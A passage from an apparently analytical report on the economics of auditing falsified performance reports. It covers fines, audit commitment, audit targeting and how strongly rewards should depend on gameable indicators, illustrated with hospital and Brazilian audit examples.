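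The illustrative model gives a similar result, except at the bottom of the scale. The next table shows how the best audit intensity changes as the penalty rises, with *k* fixed at 1 and the detection probability *d* at 0.5.

| Penalty per false unit *f* | Audit intensity | Falsification | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
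| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, doubling the fine halves both the audits and the loss, as Becker's argument implies. But when fines are small, a higher fine calls for more audits. An audit that can lead only to a trivial penalty deters almost nobody, so it isn't worth making. As the penalty grows, audits start to deter enough falsification to justify their cost.

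*Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa, 2000) proves a similar result for offences in general. In its model, people commit a harmful act if their gain exceeds the expected fine, and the government can't fine them more than they own. If offenders have no money, fines can't deter them, so the government should spend nothing on catching them. If they are somewhat richer, it should raise both the fine and the probability of detection. It should start to replace detection with higher fines only when offenders are rich enough for fines to deter most harmful acts. This turning point depends on how offenders' gains are distributed. If the gains are spread evenly over the relevant range, the fine and the probability of detection rise together as long as the expected fine is less than half the harm. The corresponding turning point in the illustrative model is an expected penalty of half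 of *b* + *h*.

On this analysis, a regulator that can impose only token fines should audit less, or ask for stronger powers first, rather than audit more to make up for the weak fines.

### Limits to the size of fines

Fines work only if the party can pay them. Becker accepted that other punishments have to supplement fines when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) showed that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may be below that of most people. The authorities have to investigate often enough to deter people with little money, and at that frequency a moderate fine is enough for the rich. A heavier one would discourage them from acts whose benefits exceed the harm. This reason for limiting fines is weaker for falsification,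 which seldom has benefits worth protecting, but a huge fine can also fall on an honest hospital if the auditor makes a mistake.

A party may also lie about what it can afford. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* studies an authority that can check an offender's wealth only through a costly audit, so wealth is a self-reported figure too. The best fine for lying about wealth equals the fine for the original offence divided by the probability of an audit. If the original fine is $100,000 and the authority audits one claim of poverty in four, the fine for a false claim should be $400,000. The best audit probability rises as audits become cheaper, and reaches one if they are cheap enough. The illustrative model behaves the same way. With *k* = 1 in the first table, cutting the cost of an audit from 0.8 to 0.5 would justify auditing every report.

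Courts may refuse to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion to the offence. *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment (2018)* notes that the standard analysis assumes they are willing to impose it. Becker recognised this problem and cited eighteenth-century England, where the law prescribed death for many lesser crimes but the authorities seldom carried it out. If judges and juries are reluctant to convict, raising the penalty may make convictions harder and more expensive to obtain, and the cheapest policy then combines a moderate penalty with a reasonable chance of conviction. In the illustrative model, *f* should therefore be the penalty that a party expects to pay after an audit has found falsification, which may be much lower than the statutory maximum. If a regulator doubles the maximum but courts uphold it half as often, the expected penalty stays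 the same.

Heavy fines also give the party more reason to hide what it has done. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine need not be the best one when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Suppose a regulator doubles *f* from 2 to 4, and hospitals respond by hiding their falsification so well that *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The effective sanction is still 1, so the regulator needs as many audits as before. The hospitals' spending on concealment also uses up resources, unlike a fine, which only transfers money.

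Regulated firms do seem to behave like this. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. Concealment can also make the offence worse. In Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues' (2013) model of price-fixing, a higher fine can lead cartels to overcharge their customers by more, because they put more effort into avoiding detection. This happens only where the authorities also run a leniency programme.

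Even when parties can hide their offences, the maximum fine is still best if their efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity, according to *Detection avoidance and deterrence (2008)*. But in that model, a tougher policy can reduce arrests even as crime rises. A regulator that catches fewer hospitals after raising its fines therefore can't conclude that hospitals have become more honest. Stanley (1995) proposes penalising the concealment as well as the offence, so that an offender who hides a crime is worse off overall than one who commits it openly. This requires investigators to be able to measure concealment cheaply. They often could when a hospital has destroyed or rewritten a record, since electronic systems tend to log such changes, but a misleading note written at the bedside would be much harder to recognise.

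### An audit experiment in Brazil

Nobody knows the values of *h*, *k* and *x* for a real hospital, but an overseer can vary the audit rate at random and observe the effect. Brazil's federal audit agency did this with local governments in an experiment it designed with two economists. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) describes the results.

The agency had been choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003, and in a typical year each had about a 5 percent chance. In May 2009 it drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This raised their chance of being audited to 25 percent, while the chance for about 5,400 other municipalities stayed at roughly 5 percent. After the year, the agency audited 30 municipalities from each group. The economists sometimes also included 60 low-risk municipalities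 that the agency had audited two months earlier. About ten auditors spent two weeks in each municipality and earned no bonus for finding problems.

The higher audit risk reduced corruption in public purchasing. In the low-risk group, auditors found evidence of corruption in about 32 percent of purchases, such as bidding that never took place or contracts steered to favoured firms. The share was about 15 percentage points lower in the high-risk group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 25 points. Almost all the reduction came from procedures that let officials restrict who could bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the change there was small and statistically insignificant.

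The quality of local health care did not improve measurably. Auditors asked households whether clinics and health workers were providing the required service. Half of the households said that a community health worker visited less often than the required once a month, and 63 percent said that the clinic was not usually open during its stated hours. None of the eight measures differed significantly between the two groups, but the estimates are imprecise. For the monthly visits, the confidence interval runs from an improvement of 21 percentage points to a deterioration of the same size, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

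Extra audit risk had no clear effect on fraud in a cash benefit for poor families either, but there was much less fraud to deter. In the group with the lower audit risk, about 5 percent of households had misreported who lived with them, and about 14 percent received an amount that did not match their income.

Litschig and Zamboni explain these differences by what happens after an audit. Purchasing officials have to document every step, which gives prosecutors evidence, and a conviction can bring fines and up to six years in prison. A health worker who stays at home risks at most losing the job, and if the worker disputes a patient's complaint, auditors can't tell who is right. In the illustrative model, raising *a* by 0.2 reduces falsification by 0.2·*x/k*, which is very little if *x* is close to zero. Benefit fraud differs from both cases because neighbours and programme staff can see how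 many children a family has without an audit.

Another possibility is that the health workers never heard about the higher risk, since the letters went only to mayors. Litschig and Zamboni can't rule this out, but they point out that mayors typically help appoint both the purchasing officials and the health workers. The agency also didn't vary the sanctions, so the explanation remains an interpretation of the pattern.

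The fall in corruption may partly reflect better hiding, because the figures come from the auditors. But corruption also fell when the economists counted only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as using a restricted procedure for a purchase too large to qualify. An earlier experiment on road building in Indonesia is also somewhat reassuring, because the irregularities that government auditors found there were correlated with the missing money that independent engineers measured.

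Officials may also have moved their corruption to funds the agency did not audit, or postponed it. Spending patterns showed no sign of this, but the economists had no direct measure of corruption in other funds or in later years. In Buenos Aires, a crackdown on the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies lowered them by about 15 percent at first, but nine months later they were only about 10 percent below their original level.

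In a rough cost-benefit estimate, Litschig and Zamboni calculate that the higher audit risk reduced the share of audited money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points, or roughly $0.5 million per municipality and $60 million for all 120. Much of that money would still have bought something useful, so they assume that only a tenth of it was actually wasted or stolen, for a saving of $6 million. Raising the risk took 24 additional audits at about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million.

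The audits would still have covered their cost if only 2 percent of the money had been wasted or stolen. But the 10-point figure is less reliable than the fall in the number of corrupt purchases. Auditors stated an amount for only about a quarter of the irregularities, so the economists counted the whole sum under inspection whenever they found corruption. Without this step, the difference was similar in relative terms but no longer statistically significant.

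Even if an estimate is favourable, raising the audit rate further may not be worthwhile. In the illustrative model, each further audit saves less than the one before because the remaining falsification is less wasteful per unit. A rise from 5 to 25 percent can therefore be worthwhile when a rise from 25 to 45 percent would not be. The higher audit risk also lasted only a year. Litschig and Zamboni think that judging whether Brazil should audit more would require a permanent increase, since officials might learn to work around it.

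## Should audits be fixed in advance, and should they depend on the report?

The calculations so far assume that an overseer keeps to the audit intensity it has announced. Economists call this *commitment*, the ability to fix an audit or reward rule in advance and still follow it after seeing the report. Commitment is hard because once the threat of an audit has deterred falsification, carrying out the audit seems to waste money. Suppose a regulator announces that it will audit half of all hospital reports, the hospitals believe it, and none of them falsifies. The audits would find nothing, and the hospitals have already reported honestly, so the regulator would save money by cancelling the audits. But hospitals that expect it to do so have no reason to be honest.

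Writing the audits into a contract may not solve the problem. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, points out that if the contract calls for random audits, outsiders can hardly tell whether the overseer is following it, because a year with few audits may be due to chance. The overseer can also save money by auditing less thoroughly. The Brazilian audit agency dealt with the first difficulty by choosing municipalities in a public lottery, but outsiders still can't tell from a lottery how carefully the auditors work. Khalil adds that a long relationship and a reputation to protect can make promises more credible, and that a regulator would have both.

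### What happens without commitment

If the overseer can't commit to audits in advance, it will audit only when it expects to gain from the audit itself, so audits will happen only if some reports are false. An invented example with all-or-nothing lies shows how many false reports are needed.

Suppose that 60 of 100 hospitals have met a target and 40 have missed it. A hospital that falsely claims to have met the target gains a bonus of $100,000. An audit costs $50,000 and has an even chance of exposing a false claim. If it does, the hospital repays the bonus and pays a $1 million penalty, and the overseer keeps both.

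If all 40 hospitals lied, the overseer would audit every claim, so hospitals would gain nothing by lying. But the overseer would audit nobody if none lied, and a hospital could then gain a lot by lying. The only stable outcome is between these extremes, in a *mixed equilibrium* where both sides are indifferent between their options and choose partly at random.

An audit of a false claim recovers half of $1.1 million on average, or $550,000. The overseer is therefore indifferent about auditing when one claim in eleven is false, so 6 of the 40 hospitals lie. The hospitals are indifferent about lying when the overseer audits two claims in eleven, or about 18 percent. At that rate, the overseer makes 12 audits, which cost $600,000 and recover the same amount on average.

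An overseer that could commit to auditing slightly more than 18 percent of claims would stop all the lying. Its 11 or so audits would cost about $545,000 and recover nothing. Without commitment, the money recovered covers the cost of the audits, but the overseer has paid six false bonuses, worth $600,000. This leaves it about $55,000 worse off than with commitment, and anyone who relies on the published results is misled about six hospitals.

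In this equilibrium, making audits cheaper reduces lying but not auditing. If an audit cost $25,000, the number of false claims would fall from six to about three, while the overseer would still audit 18 percent of claims. Doubling the bonus instead would raise the audit rate to a third of all claims and slightly reduce the number of hospitals that lie.

It also matters who receives the fines. If they went to the treasury, the overseer would recover only the bonus, which is worth $50,000 on average because half of the audits fail. That would just cover the cost of an audit, even if the overseer knew the claim was false. It would therefore have no financial reason to audit, and all 40 hospitals could lie. A regulator may also want to expose false figures to protect patients, which would help make its threat to audit credible.

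In Khalil's own model, a firm hires a contractor who knows whether its production costs are high or low. A low-cost contractor can claim high costs to get a higher payment. An audit always reveals the truth. The audit probability equals the gain from lying divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. In the hospital example, the probability is twice what this formula gives, because those audits expose only half of the false claims.

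In standard models with commitment, the firm orders less from a high-cost contractor than it would if it knew the costs, because a small order makes it less attractive to falsely claim high costs. Khalil (1997) finds in *Auditing Without Commitment* that the firm should order more when it can't commit. A large order increases what the firm saves by exposing a false claim, so the firm has more reason to audit and the contractor lies less often. But it also increases the contractor's gain from an undetected lie. This larger gain would explain why Khalil also finds that the firm audits more often when it can't commit than when it can.

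*Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* applies the problem to insurance, where policyholders can exaggerate a loss but can't invent one. Because the insurer can't commit to audits, some exaggeration persists. The best contract overpays large losses and, on average, underpays small ones. Overpaying may serve the same purpose as the large order in Khalil's model, since an insurer that pays more for a large claim saves more by exposing an exaggerated one.

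### Making the threat credible

Random lying is an inefficient way to give the overseer a reason to audit, because some liars escape. *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015) shows that a firm in the position Khalil describes can do better by using a mediator. The contractor tells the mediator its costs in confidence. The mediator then picks a contract, partly at random, and advises the firm whether to audit. The firm sees the contract but not what the contractor said.

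Suppose there are 50 low-cost and 50 high-cost contractors, an audit costs $10,000, and the penalty is $50,000. The mediator could assign 20 of the high-cost contractors and 5 of the low-cost ones to the same contract and advise the firm to audit all 25. The audits cost $250,000 and collect $250,000 in penalties from the five low-cost contractors, so the firm is just willing to follow the advice. It would not audit the 20 high-cost contractors if it knew which ones they were. A low-cost contractor has a 10 percent chance of an audit if it tells the mediator the truth and a 40 percent chance if it lies.

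In this scheme, five contractors pay the penalty even though everyone tells the mediator the truth. Pollrich's solution compensates low-cost contractors through their expected pay, but a regulator would find it hard to defend fining a hospital that had confessed. In the published version of *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) suggests that such a scheme could be put into practice through negotiated rulemaking, in which the parties work out the rules together.

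Even with a mediator, audits are worthwhile in fewer cases than with commitment. When half of the contractors have low costs, a firm that can commit should use audits if the penalty exceeds the cost of an audit. A firm that can't commit needs a penalty of more than twice that cost, and possibly an even higher one.

An overseer can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government auditing income tax returns can achieve the same welfare as under full commitment by giving a manager authority over the audits and paying them according to publicly observable aggregate figures. The government does worse if it keeps the authority and promises to act on the same figures. Pollrich cautions that studies of this kind compare delegation with simple contracts, so part of the advantage might disappear if the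 government used a mediator instead.

Paying the contractor after deciding whether to audit may be simpler. In Pollrich's model the firm pays first, but he notes that the commitment problem disappears if the payment can depend on whether an audit took place, provided that audits are perfectly accurate. A related preliminary paper, *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015), finds that an overseer without commitment may benefit from moderate penalties and from audits that sometimes err, because both can strengthen its incentive to audit. With commitment, the largest penalty and the most accurate audit are best.

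### Hospitals that attract audits by reporting more

A hospital that knows what triggers an audit can also adjust its report. Kuhn and Siciliani studied this for hospitals paid per unit of activity. In their model, the hospital can attract more patients by improving quality, and it can inflate the activity it reports. The purchaser sets the price, audits the hospital, and fines it if an audit finds fraud.

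Kuhn and Siciliani (2013), in *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts*, found that a purchaser who cannot commit to an audit policy in advance audits more intensively when the hospital reports more activity. The hospital can therefore reduce auditing by reporting less, which leads it to cut back on falsification but also on quality. The purchaser can raise the price to restore the incentive for quality, but lowering the price has the advantage of committing the purchaser to less auditing. Under some circumstances, the reasons for raising and lowering the price cancel out.

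Extending this report's own illustrative model shows why quality suffers. Let *k* = 2 and let the effective sanction *x* be 2, as in the first example. The overseer now sets the audit intensity at 0.2 times the reported figure instead of keeping it fixed. One more unit of true performance then raises the chance of an audit by 0.2, which raises the expected penalty for every false unit in the report. The party's best effort therefore falls from *b* to *b* − 0.4*m*.

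| Audit rule | Reward *b* | True effort | Falsification | Audit intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises with the report | 1 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Rises with the report | 1.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Audit intensity is the same in the first two rows, but the party puts in less effort and falsifies less when it can influence that intensity. In the last two rows, a 10 percent higher reward exactly offsets this effect, so the party behaves as it would under a fixed rule. The reduction in effort depends on *m*. A party that doesn't falsify has no penalty to fear from an audit, so it can improve its performance without worrying about attracting one.

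This example assumes the audit rule, whereas Kuhn and Siciliani derive it from the purchaser's interests. Their results depend on who sets the price and on how falsification enters the report. False activity may add to real activity, as when a hospital bills for patients who don't exist, or it may multiply real activity, so that a hospital with more real patients has more to exaggerate. German hospitals, for instance, could understate birth weights only for real babies.

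Their discussion paper of 2008, *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care*, compares purchasers with and without commitment in three cases.

| Real and false activity | Price | Outcome without commitment, compared with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add | Fixed from outside | Less auditing; lower quality, falsification and reported activity |
| Add | Set by the purchaser | Higher price; the same auditing, quality, falsification and net benefit to the purchaser |
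| Multiply | Set by the purchaser | Higher price; more auditing; lower quality and falsification; lower net benefit |

In the second case, a purchaser that cannot commit loses nothing if it can adjust the price. It pays more per unit and gets the same result, much as in the last two rows of the illustrative table. In the third case, paying more per unit no longer makes up for the lack of commitment, and quality stays lower.

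The first case contradicts Khalil, who found more auditing without commitment. In that case, the purchaser that audits more also faces more falsification. If one region has more audits and more falsification than another, a purchaser therefore cannot conclude that the audits there are failing, because hospitals there may have less reason to hold down their reports.

Giving up audits is a poor alternative when prices depend on how ill patients are. Mougeot and Naegelen (2018), in *Nonresponsiveness, Severity Auditing, and Upcoding Deterrence*, show that without audits, no payment scheme can both deter upcoding and give the sickest patients more intensive treatment. With a well-designed audit, a scheme can do both if enough patients are less severely ill.

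### Which reports to audit

An overseer that can commit to its audit policy in advance can publish a separate audit rate for each possible report. Auditing every report at the same rate would keep hospitals from softening audits by reporting less, but it would waste audits on reports that nobody would fake, since some reports are much more attractive to a liar than others.

The simplest case is a benefit that goes to everyone who scores above a threshold. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) considered a social services agency that scores applicants partly on what they say about themselves. The agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and an audit always reveals the truth. An applicant caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

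Their best policy audits all *suspicious* reports at the same rate. A report is suspicious if it qualifies for the benefit but could have come from someone who would not qualify by telling the truth. The agency should not audit a report that must be true given what it already knows, and it should always audit one that must be false. Lying costs nothing in this model and every successful lie earns the same benefit, so liars would switch to any suspicious report that the agency audited less often.

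Sorting the reports by who could have gained from lying may take an impractical amount of computation when there are many characteristics that depend on one another. The problem is harder still if the benefit goes to a fixed number of top-scoring applicants, but auditing the suspicious winners at the same rate comes close to the best policy.

When better reports earn higher payments, equal audit rates no longer work. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied this case in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In their model, each party has a true type but may report a different one, higher reported types receive higher payments, and an audit always exposes a lie. A false report earns its payment *pay* minus the expected penalty, which is the audit probability *p* times the penalty *pen* for that report. Falsifying has no other cost, so the report for which this difference is largest is the best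 lie for everyone.

Call the value of the best lie *u*. A party whose honest payment exceeds *u* tells the truth, and a party whose honest payment is below *u* lies. Lying is therefore confined to the parties with the lowest true types. This also means that the overseer gains nothing by making one lie much less attractive than another. It should bring the attractive lies down to roughly the same value, which requires *pay* − *p·pen* = *u* for each of them. Solving for the audit probability gives

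ρ(u) = (pay − u)/pen.

Das and colleagues use an example with payments of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. To ensure that no lie is worth more than the lowest honest payment, the overseer has to audit (2 − 1)/3.5, or 29 percent, of middle reports and (3 − 1)/4.5, or 44 percent, of top reports. It never audits the lowest report, because nobody gains by claiming it. If the overseer audited only 29 percent of top reports too, a false claim to the top would be worth about 1.7, compared with 1 for an honest report from the bottom, so all the parties at the bottom would make that claim.

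The overseer can also tolerate some lying. If it lets a lie be worth almost 2, it needs to audit only about 22 percent of top reports and hardly any middle ones, but the parties at the bottom will lie. Das and colleagues prove that the overseer can get as close as it likes to the best outcome by comparing a short list of schedules, two for each combination of the lowest honest type and the report that liars choose. In one of their simulations, when nearly all parties truly belong at the top, the overseer does best by letting everyone claim the top payment, because checking so many honest reports costs more than the few lies.

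### A small shortfall can be expensive

A case with two types shows how sensitive the result can be. Half of the parties are low types and half are high types. The payments are 1 and 2, the penalties are 3 and 4, and an audit costs 1. To the overseer, an honest low report is worth 3, an honest high report is worth 4, and a high report from a low type is worth 0.

A low party earns 1 if it is honest and 2 − 4*p* if it lies, where *p* is the share of high reports that the overseer audits. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.25. Everyone is honest above this rate, and the overseer's average gain per party is (4 − *p*)/2. All low parties lie below it, and the gain, including the penalties collected, is only *p*.

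At an audit rate of exactly 25 percent, low parties do equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that in such cases the parties do whatever is worst for the overseer, so its gain is 0.25. Just above 25 percent, its gain jumps to about 1.875. There is no best audit rate, because from any rate just above 25 percent the overseer could gain slightly more by moving closer to 25 percent without reaching it.

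An overseer that is unsure of its estimates should stay well above the threshold. Auditing 30 percent of high reports instead of 26 percent reduces its gain only from 1.87 to 1.85, but auditing 24 percent reduces it to 0.24. Real parties would probably not all switch at once, because they face different costs of falsifying. In the illustrative model, falsification declines gradually as audits increase. But an overseer that pays many similar parties by a simple tariff could see a sharp change.

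We can calculate the value of commitment from the same numbers, though the paper doesn't do this. When the overseer audits more than 25 percent of high reports, the audits find nothing. If it couldn't commit to these audits, the outcome would be a mixed equilibrium in which it audits a quarter of the high reports and a third of the low parties lie. Its gain would be about 1.33, instead of 1.875 with commitment.

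The result also depends on audits being accurate, and Das and colleagues do not resolve the case of noisy audits. If an audit detected a lie only half the time but never flagged an honest report as false, the overseer would have to audit half of the high reports rather than a quarter.

### Waiting for all the reports

An overseer could also look at all the reports before setting its audit rates, and audit more when unusually many reports are excellent. Das and colleagues call such rules *adaptive* and find that, under two assumptions, the best adaptive rule is essentially no better for the overseer than rates fixed in advance.

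One assumption is that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments as reports get higher. This holds in the two-type case, where the payment doubles and the penalty rises by a third. The other assumption is that each party is too small for its own report to change the overall pattern. This seems reasonable for thousands of benefit claimants or hospital bills, but less so for a few large AI developers.

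An adaptive rule can still prevent widespread lying. The overseer can announce the audit rates it will use if the reports match the pattern it expects from honest parties, and threaten to audit everyone otherwise. Widespread lying would change the pattern and trigger the audits, so it can't persist. In the two-type case, the overseer can then audit exactly 25 percent of high reports and gain the full 1.875. A fixed rate slightly above 25 percent gains almost as much without the threat.

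The overseer also needs enough auditors to carry out its threat. If everyone in the two-type case claimed to be high, it would have to audit more than a quarter of all parties to make lying unprofitable. When everyone is honest, only half of the reports are high, and auditing a quarter of those takes half as many audits. The overseer therefore needs about twice the capacity it expects to use. If it had only enough staff for the honest case, it could be unable to deter widespread lying, because each liar reduces the chance that the auditors will reach the others.

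Setting fixed rates also requires information, because the overseer has to know how common each true type is. Das and colleagues offer a method for an overseer who doesn't know this and faces new parties in each round. The overseer tries different schedules from the short list and gradually favours those that have worked well. Over many rounds, the overseer's average loss relative to the best fixed schedule shrinks towards zero.

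### Repeated audits

Repeated dealings also let the overseer punish dishonesty without fines. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025), a planner gives a resource to one of several agents in each round, based on how much each claims to value it. The planner can audit the winner but can't fine it or take the resource back, and doesn't know in advance how much each agent usually values the resource.

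A planner that audits every winner with the same fixed probability can reduce welfare loss only by auditing more. Dai and colleagues do much better by adjusting the audits to each agent's record and treating dishonest agents less favourably in later rounds. The total welfare loss stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the rounds, so the guaranteed maximum roughly doubles between 1,000 rounds and a million. Doubling the number of agents can raise this maximum up to eightfold. The method therefore suits settings where a few agents deal with the planner many times.

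The mechanism replaces fines, but it still relies on the planner following its announced rules throughout. It depends less on audits being accurate. In the main model, an audit reveals the winner's true value exactly, but Dai and colleagues extend their results to audits with random errors and to audits whose outcome the agent can distort.

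## How strongly should rewards depend on an indicator that can be falsified?

An overseer that can't audit well can still discourage falsification by paying less for a good report, but lower pay also discourages real work. To weigh these effects, this report's illustrative model also includes *v*, the value of each unit of true effort to patients or users. The overseer now chooses the indicator weight *b* as well as the audit intensity *a*.

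### The best reward in the illustrative model

If every report were honest, the overseer would set *b* equal to *v*, because the party would then stop exactly where further effort costs more than it is worth. With falsification, the same reward also pays for false units, and the overseer wants to make this sum as large as possible:

vb − b²/2 − km²/2 − hm − c·a

The first two terms are the value and the cost of the party's effort, since the party chooses *e* = *b*. The other terms are the losses from falsification and the cost of audits, as before. The reward again cancels out because it is a transfer.

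Suppose the overseer is already auditing and raises *b* by one small unit. To keep falsification where it was, it has to raise the expected penalty by the same amount. Each unit of *a* adds *x* to that penalty, so audit intensity has to rise by 1/*x*, at a cost of *c/x*. In return the overseer gets one more unit of effort, which is worth *v* and costs the party *b*. It should stop when *v* − *b* equals *c/x*, which gives

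b* = v − c/x.

An overseer that doesn't audit has to accept *b/k* false units. One more unit of reward then adds 1/*k* false units, and each of them wastes *km* in resources, which here equals *b*, and does *h* in harm. Setting the gain from effort, *v* − *b*, equal to (*b* + *h*)/*k* gives

b* = (vk − h)/(k + 1).

The table uses the invented values *v* = 2, *k* = 1, *h* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8. The last column is the sum above.

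| Effective sanction *x* | Best reward *b* | Audit intensity | Falsification | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

An overseer with weaker sanctions should offer a weaker reward. Auditing stops being worthwhile when *x* falls below 0.64, and the best reward then stays at 0.75, less than half of what the effort is worth. If the overseer in the last row set the reward at the effort's full value of 2, it would do better to ignore the indicator, because the net value would be −1 without audits and about −0.5 if it audited every report.

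Ignoring the indicator can be the best policy. The second formula gives zero or less when *vk* is no more than *h*, which in this example means a *k* of 0.25 or below. Records that easy to falsify shouldn't affect anyone's pay if no auditor can check them.

If records become harder to falsify, the overseer can offer a higher reward, which may increase falsification. When the overseer can't audit at all, raising *k* from 0.5 to 1 raises the best reward from 0.33 to 0.75 and falsification from 0.67 to 0.75. Falsification declines only at higher values of *k*, to 0.46 when *k* is 3. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find a similar effect in markets where a score sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan. If most of the variation in the score comes from gaming, making the score somewhat harder to game raises the market's trust in it faster than it reduces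 opportunities to game it, so gaming increases. This doesn't happen when the score only ranks candidates for a fixed number of places.

### Targets, ceilings and minimum standards

The formulas assume that the overseer knows how good each party is. In the 2009 model by Kuhn and Siciliani, only the provider knows its ability. A purchaser can offer several targets for measured quality, each with its own payment, and let providers choose. But a very able provider may then pick an easy target and keep the money it saves on effort.

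When the best contract gives each level of ability its own target, Kuhn and Siciliani find that the possibility of manipulation lowers the effort the purchaser should aim for and raises the targets. A variant of the illustrative model shows one way both can happen, even without hidden ability. Suppose the value of effort declines, so that the next unit is worth 2 − *e*, and let *k* be 1, with no audits and no harm *h*. With honest reports, the best effort and the best target are both 1. A party that can falsify would meet a target of 1 with half a unit of effort and half a false unit. At that level, the next unit of effort is worth 1.5, so the overseer raises the target, but only to 1.33, where true effort is 0.67.

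Kuhn and Siciliani find that if the value of additional quality declines fast enough as quality rises (the benefit is sufficiently *concave*), the purchaser should use *pooling*, which means giving providers of different true ability the same target or reward. Depending on the case, the best contract pools the high-ability providers or all of them.

An example with two hypothetical hospitals shows why separate targets can fail. Without effort, one hospital would have a quality of 0 and the other a quality of 1. At quality *q*, the next unit of quality is worth 6 − 3*q*, and *k* is again 1.

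| | Less able hospital | More able hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality without effort | 0 | 1 |
| Best effort | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Falsification | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| True quality | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Target that produces this | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The overseer wants more effort from the less able hospital, because its patients gain more from each improvement. But a hospital under more pressure also falsifies more, and this pushes the less able hospital's ideal target up to 2.4, above the more able hospital's 2.2. No payments can make the two hospitals choose these targets. Moving from 2.2 to 2.4 costs the less able hospital 0.23 and the more able one only 0.13, so any bonus large enough to attract the less able hospital to the higher target also attracts the more able one. If the two types are equally common, the best the overseer can do is set a single target of 2.3. This problem wouldn't arise with honest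 reports, because the ideal target would then be higher for the more able hospital (1.75) than for the less able one (1.5).

Both hospitals then report 2.3, although their true qualities are 1.15 and 1.65. The single target may still be the right way to pay hospitals, but patients cannot use the published figures to choose between them.

Kuhn and Siciliani see pooling as a rationale for quality ceilings and minimum standards. A target shared by the ablest providers works as a ceiling, because the purchaser pays nothing extra for exceeding it, while a target shared by all providers works as a minimum standard. But a ceiling also removes the reward for real improvement above it, and a standard that brings a lump-sum payment recreates the temptation that led German maternity staff to record birth weights just below a threshold.

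*Performance Indicators for Quality with Adverse Selection, Gaming and Inequality Aversion* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2007), an earlier version of the analysis, adds that pooling may be optimal when the cost of manipulation is intermediate. The upper limit makes sense because a hospital falsifies little when doing so is very expensive, so its target tracks its quality. The lower limit is less intuitive. Perhaps when anyone can meet targets by falsifying, the targets affect true quality so little that it hardly matters how the purchaser sets them. The paper also considers a purchaser that dislikes inequality between patients, which should pay for higher quality and accept less variation between providers if low quality leaves patients with little benefit.

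### Why a flatter rule is more accurate

Overseers often use an indicator to make a decision, such as how many patients to send to a hospital, and care mainly about getting that decision right. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this kind of overseer should also respond weakly to the report, even if it doesn't mind what the party spends on falsifying. In their model, the party reports

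x = η + mβγ.

Two of these letters have a different meaning in the illustrative model, so the table translates.

| Symbol in Frankel and Kartik | Meaning | Counterpart in the illustrative model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *x* | The reported figure | *e* + *m* |
| η | The figure without falsification | *e* |
| β | How strongly the decision responds to the report | *b* |
| γ | This party's gaming ability | A high γ means a low *k* |
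| *m* | How manipulable the indicator is for everyone | A high *m* means a low *k* |

The amount of falsification is the product *mβγ*. It grows with the weight the overseer puts on the report and with the party's ability or willingness to falsify. The overseer chooses a decision of the form βx + β₀, where β₀ is a constant, and its loss is the squared difference between that decision and η.

As in the illustrative model, the overseer could subtract a uniform amount of falsification, here through β₀, so the damage comes from differences in gaming ability and depends on β. In an invented example with *m* = 1, Hospital A has a true figure of 8 and a gaming ability of 2, while Hospital B has a true figure of 9 and a gaming ability of 0.5. With β = 1, A reports 10 and B reports 9.5, so the worse hospital looks better. With β = 0.5, A reports 9 and B reports 9.25, so the hospitals are ranked correctly.

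Frankel and Kartik describe how an overseer might arrive at its weight. It starts with data from a time when nothing depended on the indicator, finds that a report one point higher goes with true performance one point higher, and sets the weight β to 1. Parties then start to falsify, which weakens the relationship, so the overseer gathers new data and lowers the weight. The parties respond by falsifying less, and the overseer adjusts again. This may continue until the weight fits the data gathered while it is in use, for example at 0.7. They call such a weight a *fixed point*.

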